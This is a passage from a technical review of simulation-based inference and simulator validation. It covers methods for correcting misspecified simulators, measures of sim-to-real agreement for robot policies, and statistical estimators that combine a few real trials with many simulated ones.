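If the developers can identify the faulty mechanism, they can repair the simulator. Otherwise, they can try to make the network robust to the error, but every method for this relies on an assumption about what the error looks like. Some methods also rely on the alarm. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes one that adjusts its summaries only if the MMD exceeds a threshold set on held-out simulations, so it doesn't correct contamination too weak to trigger the alarm.

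Pierre and colleagues ran two simulators with the same cosmological parameters and dropped every summary whose average differed between them by more than one standard deviation. This removed nearly half of the 3,677 summaries. They then trained the network to transform the rest so that the real observation moved closer to the simulated ones. The earlier bias in σ8 disappeared in a third simulator, which they had not used for training or selection.

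This method assumes that summaries on which two simulators agree are also right about the real universe, so it does not remove errors that both simulators share. If training pushes the real and simulated data together too strongly, all inputs end up looking alike and the network returns the prior. Once training has moved the observation into the simulated range, finding it there is no longer evidence that the simulator is right.

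### Learning the error from unlabelled data

In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) keep all the summaries and model the error explicitly. They assume a real observation is a simulated one plus random error, and that the parameters mean the same thing in both. In the version they recommend, the error is normally distributed around zero, with a spread that can depend on the parameters. The method learns this spread from real observations without known answers, while also adjusting the posterior.

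They tested it on four tasks, each with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations. The "real" data were also simulated, with a deliberate change, so the right answers were known and could be used for scoring. In the table, a calibration score of 0 is ideal and a negative score means overconfidence. The worst score of any method in the study was −0.49.

| Task and change in the "real" data | Calibration, ordinary network | Calibration, learned error | Parameter error, ordinary network | Parameter error, learned error |
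|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour: cells missing from the core | −0.44 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| Epidemic: weekend cases reported late | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Pendulum: 20% noise instead of 5% | −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Stars: unusually few metals | −0.29 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 1.59 |

The method mainly corrected the stated uncertainty. The estimates clearly improved only for the epidemic, and they got worse for the pendulum. O'Callaghan and colleagues report poor coverage when the method has very few real observations, and stable results with more than about 100. When the simulator was correct, the posteriors were slightly too wide. The method depends on whether the chosen form of error can describe the real one. It would learn nothing useful for the R0 network, because the real growth curves already match simulated ones.

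### Using a few labelled cases

Real cases with known answers can reveal errors that can't be detected from the inputs alone. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes RoPE, a method that uses such cases. For each labelled case, the developers run the simulator at the true parameter value. They then adjust the part of the network that compresses real inputs until the compressed real input is similar to its compressed simulated counterpart. For new cases, RoPE matches a batch of real inputs to fresh simulations by optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between matched inputs and lets each real input match several simulations in part. This matching allows for the uncertainty that remains because the labelled set is small.

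Labelled cases could correct the R0 network. Suppose contact tracing has established an R0 of 2.0 for several real outbreaks that grew at 0.1 per day. The simulator uses a 5-day infectious period, so its outbreaks grow at 0.2 per day at that R0. The network can learn from these cases to treat a real growth rate of 0.1 as a simulated rate of 0.2, and so output 2.0. The correction holds only for outbreaks that, like these, have a 10-day infectious period.

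*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) identifies two limits of RoPE. RoPE assumes that a real observation adds no information about the parameters beyond what its simulated counterpart contains, so it would ignore any useful signal that the simulator lacks. It also needs the full batch of test cases at once, so it can't be used when cases arrive one at a time. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied optimal transport, calibrated with control data, to a particle-physics example and concluded that this corrected the misspecification adequately for inference.

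### Using written side information

Labelled cases are often unavailable, but people may have written down the circumstances of an observation, such as the restrictions in force during an epidemic. *MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this text to correct the input. A small network predicts from the text how far the real data have shifted from the simulated data, and the method subtracts this shift before passing the data to the inference network.

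To learn the shift, the method needs real observations with their texts, each paired with a simulator run at the same inputs. Arunkumar and colleagues emphasise that it requires no known parameter values. The pairs were easy to obtain in their benchmarks because they made the "real" data by altering simulated data. But for a real system, running the simulator at the same inputs seems to require the hidden parameters, which are the missing labels. They also offer an alternative that compares only the distributions of real and simulated data under each set of circumstances.

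Arunkumar and colleagues measured how much of the gap each method closed between an uncorrected network and one given the true shift. On three artificial problems, using text closed 91% to 95% of the gap, while a simplified version of RoPE with 500 labelled cases closed at most 28%. Using labels worked better on an epidemic problem with reporting delays, closing 99.8% against 87% for text. The comparison may understate how well RoPE works, since they had to reimplement it because its developers had released no code. On one problem, their full version did worse than the uncorrected network when it matched 12 observations at a time. Matching 200 at a time improved the results, but they were still worse than the uncorrected network's, and the team acknowledges that larger batches might help further.

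According to the theory, the amount of information the text carries about the shift limits the possible benefit, and uninformative text does no harm. In one experiment, replacing the text with pure noise made little difference. But when the text carried only weak information, errors in learning the correction outweighed its benefit, and the gap grew by 36%.

For real COVID-19 data, Arunkumar and colleagues used a variant that estimates the shift as the difference between the observed data and what the simulator predicts from the network's own posterior. Over 284 two-week windows from four countries, this cut the average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly the model predicts the observed data, from 6.93 to 3.16. They attribute the improvement to a broader posterior that accounts for variation within each set of circumstances. Better predictions of case counts don't show that the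 parameters are right, and this variant can't correct an error that the parameter estimates already compensate for, as in the R0 example, where the estimated shift would be zero.

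## Measuring whether simulated results predict real ones

An unfamiliar input is a warning, but it doesn't show how often a model fails. With robots, a validator can usually measure the failure rate by watching whether the robot completes its task. In a paired trial, the same policy attempts the same task from the same starting conditions in the simulator and on the hardware. If the results agree across several policies, developers can do part of their testing in the simulator, which is much faster. If the results disagree, a high score in the simulator is weak evidence that a policy will work on the hardware.

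### How to run paired trials

1. Build a replica of the real test scene in the simulator, and match the robot's dimensions, cameras and control code.
2. Fix a set of starting positions and goals, and use the same set in both worlds.
3. Choose several policies that differ in quality about as much as the ones the simulator will later have to tell apart.
4. Run every policy from every starting position in both worlds, with the same definition of success.
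5. Plot each policy as a point, with its simulated score on one axis and its real score on the other.

Step 2 takes some care with loose objects. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) overlaid the simulated starting scene on the live camera picture so that an operator could move the real objects until they matched the simulated ones.

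Replicating the real scene in simulation rules out an easier room as the reason for a difference in scores, but it also limits the result to rooms and tasks like the ones tested.

### Robots that cut corners

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) proposed judging simulators by how well their results predict real ones. They studied Habitat, a simulator used for a 2019 navigation competition, and asked whether policies that did well in it would also do well on a real robot.

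The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, had to drive to a point given by its distance and direction, and stop within 20 cm of it. Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then tested nine policies, all trained in simulation on scans of 72 other buildings. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. Each policy drove five routes in each layout, three times in the real room and three times in simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

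With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short paths, gave a correlation of 0.603. By that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in a different order in the simulator than in the real room.

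One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot's bumpers made it stop. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through an obstacle. Policies had learned to use this to cut corners, and some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route.

Kadian and colleagues then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and reduced the order changes from nine to five.

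These higher figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the same nine policies were used both to choose the settings and to score them. This creates an optimisation bias like the one in policy selection, and testing the chosen settings on new policies would have given a fairer figure. Turning off sliding is easy to justify anyway, since the real robot doesn't slide, but removing all movement error is harder because real motors are never exact. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may have been wrong.

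### Correlation and ranking errors

The correlation in these studies is usually Pearson's. If policy i has a simulated success rate Sᵢ and a real one Rᵢ, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²).

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates equals 1 when the points, one per policy, lie exactly on a rising straight line. Developers who want to pick the best policy care more about whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, and about how much real performance they would lose by picking the wrong one. SIMPLER, a 2024 set of simulated manipulation tests, introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) for this purpose. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) counts two policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order as a violation of size |Rᵢ −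 Rⱼ|, the difference between their real success rates. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, so 0 is best.

The table gives an example with three policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The sum in the numerator of r is 0.0367, and each sum of squares in the denominator is 0.0467, so r is about 0.79. The simulator puts B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.1, so MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. A developer who used the simulator to choose between B and C would pick the one whose real success rate is 10 percentage points lower, but one who used it to find the best of the three would choose correctly.

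MMRV can make a useless simulator look acceptable. If all three policies always failed in the simulator, r would be undefined, but MMRV would be only 0.17, compared with 0.27 for a simulator that completely reversed the policies' ranking. MMRV also can't exceed the difference between the best and worst real success rates, so it is always small when the policies are about equally good.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem. In one simulator, nearly every policy failed to thread a rope through a clip. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.237, and the MMRV was 0.270. A version of their own simulator with the wrong colours had a much better correlation, 0.714, but a worse MMRV, 0.343. Reporting both measures along with the plot is therefore worthwhile.

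### Reconstructed scenes

Many recent studies build the replica from photographs or video. A common technique is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues combined this with models that treat soft objects as masses joined by springs, and set the springs' stiffness from videos of a person handling each object.

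Researchers tested saved versions of four kinds of policy from different stages of training. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.944 for packing a plush toy into a box (16 versions, 20 real trials each), 0.901 for threading a rope (15 versions, 27 trials each) and 0.915 for pushing a T-shaped block to a target (12 versions, 16 trials each).

Different flaws mattered most in different tasks. Without colour correction, the correlation for the block fell from 0.915 to 0.529, probably because the policies misjudged the block's position. Replacing the fitted friction with wrong values barely changed the correlation. For the toy, using one stiffness value for all the springs lowered the correlation to 0.694, a larger drop than wrong colours caused.

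Zhang and colleagues also replayed the motor commands from real runs in the simulator. This tests only the physics, because the policy no longer reacts to simulated images. For the rope, 300 of the 405 real runs succeeded, as did 304 of the replays. The totals were close because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, but the outcome differed in 52 runs. A simulator can therefore match the overall success rate and still be unreliable at predicting individual runs.

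In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a robot's workspace from a short video and compared three policies on two tasks, with 15 real trials per policy on each task. The correlations between simulated and real results were 0.98 and 0.99. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly simulation misorders the policies, was 0 for both tasks.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) makes a looser comparison, between scores from a simulator with more than 230,000 indoor scenes and real results that other research groups had already published. For picking up objects, the correlation was 0.96 with results from 752 real attempts in RoboArena, a benchmark that combines real tests from different sites. The paper's account of this result doesn't state the number of policies. The trials were not paired, because the scenes differed, and the real scores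 gave partial credit for incomplete attempts. The result suggests that the simulator captures a policy's general quality, but not that it predicts success in a particular kitchen.

The ranking also depended on how the instruction was worded. In Kim and colleagues' simulator, a newer policy beat an older one by 14 percentage points with most wordings, but the two were within 1 point of each other with wordings that were common in the policies' training data. A correlation measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another.

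### Testing policies in generated video

Some developers now replace the physics engine with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, the network generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. This avoids modeling every object by hand, but small errors can build up, and an object may vanish.

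In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on recordings of real robots. They used it to simulate eight policies, starting from the first images of RoboArena trials, for a total of 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored the runs from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their real-world ranking scores from RoboArena.

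That figure depends partly on the scoring. When Jeon and colleagues counted only full successes, the correlation fell to 0.901. Their 0-to-5 scale gives a policy partial credit if the generated video breaks down after the robot has reached the object, so that the simulator's error doesn't count against the policy. Partial credit is reasonable for ranking policies, but the score no longer estimates how often the robot will succeed. The choice of judge also mattered. With Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.944 for the 0-to-5 scores and 0.876 for full successes.

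Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room. The correlation with RoboArena scores was still 0.970, and they suggest that developers could use the method to test policies before deploying them in such places. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the real scores still came from ordinary RoboArena scenes. The experiment shows that changing the background hardly affected the ranking of the policies. If some policies performed much worse in a real mine, a simulator that kept the ranking the same would be wrong.

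### What improves the correlation

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three existing simulators using five vision-language-action models and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. They did 1,115 real runs and 11,800 simulated ones.

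| Simulator | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena had a correlation of 0.987 when the wording changed, but only 0.241 when the lighting and image quality did. It could be a good test of robustness to new wording but a poor test of robustness to visual changes.

The simulators that ranked policies most accurately also best matched the real robot on which changes reduced success most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced success most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order, whereas in VLA-Arena new layouts reduced success much more than unfamiliar objects did. The link between the two kinds of accuracy makes sense, but the evidence comes from only three simulators.

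The researchers also found that fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations from REALM can make the simulated results better predictors of real ones. They did this so that REALM's unfamiliar images would not mask differences in skill. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved MMRV. The best results came with 10 demonstrations per task. With 20, REALM matched the real effects of the changes less well than with no fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator.

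These differences are uncertain because each real success rate for one policy and one type of change comes from only about 45 runs. Its standard error can be as large as 7 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar policies. Fine-tuning a policy only for the simulated test can also weaken the pairing between simulated and real results, because the policy scored in simulation then differs from the one that runs on the robot.

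### How a high correlation can mislead

A correlation from a few policies is imprecise. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated with Fisher's standard formula.

| Study | Policies | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, after tuning | 9 | 0.844 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| Zhang and colleagues, toy | 16 | 0.944 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| Zhang and colleagues, rope | 15 | 0.901 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
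| Zhang and colleagues, block | 12 | 0.915 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Jeon and colleagues, 0-to-5 score | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Jeon and colleagues, full successes | 8 | 0.901 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Sato and colleagues, each task | 3 | 0.98 and 0.99 | formula needs at least 4 |

The formula assumes that the policies are independent draws from one population. Zhang and colleagues' policies include several versions from the same training runs, so the true intervals for their results are probably wider. With three policies, random simulated scores would give the right order one time in six and a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time. Sato and colleagues found the right order in two tasks, which is less likely to be luck but is still weak evidence.

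A wide range of quality among the policies also raises the correlation. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and don't depend on how good the policy is. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation will be about 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be about 0.45 with the same simulator. Including half-trained policies widens the range and so makes a simulator look better. A developer choosing between two good candidates needs to know how well the simulator predicts results for policies of similar quality.

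Combining tasks in one correlation can be even more misleading. Suppose two policies really succeed 80% and 90% of the time on an easy task, and 10% and 20% on a hard one. A simulator that swaps the two scores within each task ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks, yet the correlation over all four points is 0.96. The correlation is high only because the simulated scores are higher on the easy task than on the hard one. Validators can avoid this by calculating the correlation separately for each task.

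### The right order with the wrong success rate

Neither Pearson correlation nor MMRV changes if a simulator underestimates every policy by the same amount. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, five of the six simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low, and the sixth matched the real one. One success in 15 trials changes a success rate by almost 7 points, so any one of these gaps could be chance. But if each gap were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only about 6% of the time.

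An underestimate like this doesn't matter for choosing the best policy, but if the intended use requires, say, 80% success, a developer might reject a policy that is good enough. An overestimate would be worse, and it can be large, as it was for Jin and colleagues' hammer task. A validator should therefore also report the average and largest differences between simulated and real success rates.

### Policies trained in the simulator that scores them

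Most of these newer studies tested policies trained mainly on real demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues trained only on real data, as did Sato and colleagues in their correlation experiment. Unlike a policy trained only on real data, a policy trained in the simulator used to score it has had ample opportunity to learn that simulator's flaws. The simulator's errors may then grow with the simulated score, so a correlation measured on policies trained with real data may not hold for policies trained in the simulator.

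Kadian and colleagues' study is the clearest exception, because all nine of their policies were trained in simulation. Their first result, 0.18, shows what can happen when policies can exploit a flaw in the simulator that scores them. Singh's walking policies, discussed earlier, are a more extreme case.

DREAM also shows that a simulator can rank policies well without being a good source of training data for all of them. After the correlation test, Sato and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations generated from the same reconstructions. On the task of putting two pieces of fruit on a plate, where the correlation had been 0.99, a small policy called SmolVLA succeeded in 6.7% of real trials after training on generated data, compared with 26.7% after training on human demonstrations. The difference could be chance, since it is one success against four, and a larger policy did slightly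 better with the generated data. Sato and colleagues didn't report simulated scores for the policies trained this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correlation would have held for them.

Developers validating a simulation-trained policy should include policies of the same kind in the paired trials, preferably saved at several stages of training. If the simulated score keeps rising after the real score levels off or starts to fall, the policy is probably learning the simulator's flaws, and developers should stop using that simulator to choose between later versions.

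## Estimating real performance from few real trials and many simulated ones

A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still get every success rate wrong, so a developer who needs the actual rate has to measure it on hardware. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it takes about 100 real runs to report one rate with a worst-case margin of error of ten percentage points. Pairing each real run with a simulated one can reduce that number. The pairs show the simulator's average error, which the developer can use to correct the success rate from a much larger set of simulated runs.

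### Correcting the simulated average

The statistics come from prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for studies with few measurements but many machine-learning predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted it to robots and called the result SureSim. In its simplest form it works like this:

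1. Draw test conditions, such as objects and starting positions, at random from the range that the intended use covers.
2. Build a simulated replica of each condition and run the policy in all of them.
3. Choose n of the conditions at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
4. Average the simulated scores of the other N conditions, and add the average real-minus-simulated difference over the n pairs.

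If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the unpaired simulations and the second over the pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 31 of 50 real trials (62%), 39 of the 50 matching simulations (78%), and 80% of 1,000 further simulations. In the paired trials, the simulator overstated the success rate by 16 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 80% − 16% = 64%. This is slightly above the observed 62% because the robot did worse in the 50 matching simulations than in the other 1,000, which suggests that the 50 paired conditions were harder than average.

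The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, because over many repetitions the two simulated averages cancel and leave the true mean of Y. If a simulator predicted success every time, the estimate would be 1 + (0.62 − 1) = 0.62, the same as the estimate from the real trials alone.

The cancellation depends on how the developers choose the conditions. The real trials must be a random sample from the conditions of use. If they cover only a tidy table in good light, the estimate applies only to those conditions, no matter how many simulations the developers add. The developers must also draw the paired and unpaired simulations from the same range and build them in the same way, or the correction from one set won't fit the other. They can't reuse real trials on which they tuned the simulator, because it will match those unusually well. Carelessly matching real trials to their replicas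 makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the replicas are right on average.

### When simulations make the estimate worse

The squared standard error of the estimate is Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N. As *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sets out, the variance of the difference is

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f,

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. This is a correlation across trials of a single policy, unlike the correlations across policies that developers use to judge rankings. A simulator can have a high value of one and a low value of the other.

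In the example, σ_Y² is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236, and σ_f² is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. The 50 real trials alone give a standard error of 0.069. The table shows the result of adding the simulations, first using the formula above and then with the best possible weight on the simulated results. "Worth" is the number of real trials that would give the same standard error without a simulator.

| Correlation ρ | Pairs with different outcomes, of 50 | Standard error, full weight | Worth | Standard error, best weight | Worth |
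|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0.091 | 28 | 0.069 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.082 | 35 | 0.067 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 0.071 | 46 | 0.063 | 59 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.059 | 68 | 0.056 | 76 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the simulations are as good as 18 extra real trials. With 0.2, they do harm, and the developer would have been better off ignoring them. If the number of simulations is unlimited, they help only when Var(Y − f) is smaller than σ_Y², which means that σ_f² must be smaller than 2ρσ_Yσ_f. The break-even correlation is therefore

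ρ = σ_f / (2σ_Y) = 0.414 / (2 × 0.485) ≈ 0.43.

With only 1,000 simulations, their own sampling error raises it to about 0.45.

### Weighting the simulated results

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid most of this harm by giving the simulated results a weight λ. The estimate becomes the real average plus λ times the gap between the unpaired and the paired simulated averages. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight is

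λ = ρσ_Y / [σ_f(1 + n/N)],

or 0.67 in the example when ρ is 0.6 and 0.22 when ρ is 0.2. The corresponding estimates are 0.633 and 0.624.

Even with the best weight and unlimited simulations, n pairs give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) real trials. With a correlation of 0.6, 50 pairs can give the precision of 78 real trials, and matching 100 takes a correlation of 0.71. Once N is much larger than n, improving the simulator helps far more than running it more times.

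In practice, the developers have to estimate the best weight from the same few trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that the resulting intervals may be no better than those from real data alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that they are always better, but this is true only in the limit of many real measurements. For normally distributed scores and unlimited simulations, weighting helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 trials and 0.35 with 10. Reusing the trials also tends to make the intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 measurements and a correlation of 0.81, the weighted intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the measurements alone.

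Developers can avoid the narrow intervals by splitting the trials in half, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other. With 50 trials, this raises the threshold to 0.21, so at a correlation of 0.2 the estimate would be very slightly worse than with no simulator. But even a useless simulator would raise the variance by only about 4% with 50 trials, whereas full weight would make the 50 trials in the example only as informative as 28.

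Badithela and colleagues advise checking that the real-minus-simulated differences vary less than the real scores before running simulations at large scale. A small pilot gives only a rough indication of this. For example, if 20 pairs of real and simulated scores have a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.05 to 0.72, so the simulations might be useless or very helpful.

### SureSim on a robot arm

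Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim, which gives the simulations full weight, on a Franka Panda robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For the paired simulations, they made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For the other simulations, they used objects from an existing library. They evaluated two policies. The first, a diffusion policy, had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The second, π0, is a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

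They repeated the analysis on 100 random draws of 60 pairs, with 700 further simulations for the diffusion policy and about 2,100 for π0. For each draw, they worked out how many real trials alone would give an equally narrow 90% interval.

| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
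| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings are smaller than the variances suggest. By the formula above, the diffusion policy's 60 pairs should be worth more than 100 real trials, a saving of over 40%. The difference is probably mostly due to the interval Badithela and colleagues use, which is wider because it is guaranteed to be valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Each trial of the diffusion policy also tested one object from five starting positions, so 60 trials took 300 runs on the robot.

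In the last test, π0 nearly always succeeded, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores themselves, so using the simulations could only add noise to the estimate.

The two π0 tests differ only in a fourth starting position, which was hard both in reality and in simulation. If the four positions were equally common, the averages imply a real score of about 0.35 at the fourth and 0.98 at the others. Position alone would then explain about 54% of the variance in the real scores, while the simulated scores, which have a correlation of 0.59 with the real ones, explain only 35%. Testing equal numbers of objects at each position (stratified sampling) would therefore have improved the estimate more than the simulations did.

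The experiments also fit poorly with the assumption that the paired and unpaired conditions come from the same range. With four positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in the paired simulations but 0.772 in the additional simulations, which used library objects. The formula treats this gap as chance variation in which pairs were drawn, so it lowers the estimate from 0.825 to about 0.78. But these figures are averages over 100 draws, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The library objects were probably harder, in which case 0.78 is too low for the 120 real objects. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

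### Control variates in driving

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) arrived at almost the same method in *Sim2Val* through control variates, an older technique that uses a second, correlated quantity to estimate an average more precisely. Their estimator is the weighted formula above. They applied it to real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, so each recording has a simulated counterpart.

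The intersection data consisted of 138 real recordings, each paired with a simulation, and 781 further simulations. For the average distance to the nearest vehicle, the simulations cut the variance by 82.9%, close to the 85% that a perfect simulator could achieve with that many simulations. Without the simulations, the same precision would have required 807 real recordings. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 further simulations, the reduction was 69.5%.

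The correlations were above 0.9, much higher than in SureSim's experiments. One likely reason is that the distance to the nearest vehicle depends mostly on the other vehicles' positions, which the simulator takes from the recording. By contrast, whether a toy slips out of a gripper depends on details of shape and friction that a photograph doesn't show.

The method helped much less with a four-legged robot whose policy had been trained in simulation. Across 200 pairs, the correlation between the simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and the variance barely changed. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They estimated that such a network was as useful as running 38% more real tests, but this figure appears to leave out the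 50 training pairs. The overall variance fell by only about 6%, so the 200 real trials gave about the same precision as 213 would have without simulation.

Badithela and colleagues object that intervals from control variates are not guaranteed to be valid when real trials are few. In some of their tests on artificial data with 100 pairs, these intervals contained the true value less often than stated, and even less often as they added simulations. Luo and colleagues themselves point out that an average can hide safety-critical failures. Finding rare failures takes many more trials, or trials that target them.

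### Doing without pairs

Pairing is often impractical because someone has to reproduce every real scene in the simulator. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a network that predicts the real score from the starting conditions. In one test, a robot had to stack a red cube on a green one. They trained the network on 5,000 simulated attempts and then on real ones, giving it only a picture of the scene before the robot moved. They had 100 real attempts and always calculated the correction on ones the network had not trained on. For the large sample, they photographed 200 more arrangements of the real cubes without running the robot. The variance of the estimated success rate fell in every version of the test.

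In a driving test, using results from five earlier versions of a policy to help evaluate the newest one reduced the variance by 38.4%. The "real" results in that test came from a more elaborate simulation, so it provides little evidence about the gap between simulation and the road. The method also needs samples from the actual conditions of use that are easy to collect, such as the photographs of the real cubes.

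Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to place bets on real trials. For each possible success rate μ, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that μ is wrong. Each real trial multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(y − μ),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is now the stake, which the gambler chooses before the trial. If μ is correct, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The validator can therefore rule out every rate against which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining rates form a 95% interval.

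Suppose the gambler bets against a rate of 0.5 with a stake of 1. Each success multiplies the money by 1.5, so eight successes in a row are enough to rule out 0.5. If simulators predict a success rate of 95%, the money grows fastest with a stake of 1.8. Each success then multiplies the money by 1.9, and five in a row are enough. But a single failure cuts the money to a tenth at this stake, rather than to half at the lower one.

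A bad simulator can thus widen the interval but never make it invalid, provided that the real trials are a random sample from the conditions of use. The validator can also check the result after each trial and stop early. Chen and Weng report intervals in their experiments about 52% narrower than those of existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

### Scale factors in particle physics

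Particle physicists have long used real data to correct classifiers trained on simulations. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Physicists studying the Higgs boson need to pick out b-jets, the ones that contain a particle with a bottom quark. They train classifiers on simulated collisions, where they know the origin of each jet. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025), on a classifier called GN2 at one of the collider's main experiments, explains that correcting every variable the simulation gets wrong is impractical. Physicists therefore measure the classifier's efficiency, the share of true b-jets that it accepts, directly in real collisions. The correction is the scale factor:

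scale factor = efficiency in data / efficiency in simulation.

If the classifier accepts 70% of simulated b-jets and the scale factor is 0.95, it accepts 66.5% of real ones. Physicists then give each accepted simulated b-jet a weight of 0.95 in their analyses. In the robot example, the same approach gives 0.80 × 0.62/0.78 = 0.636, close to the earlier estimate of 0.64. This method suits collisions because it requires only averages, and nobody can repeat a particular collision in a simulator.

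Real jets come without labels, which makes the efficiency hard to measure. In *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) selected collisions with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets. Many of these contain a pair of top quarks, which almost always decay into bottom quarks. Even in the purest part of the sample, only about 58% of the collisions had two true b-jets. The collaboration therefore used three other groups of collisions, with larger shares of non-b-jets, to estimate the mixture of jet types and the efficiency together.

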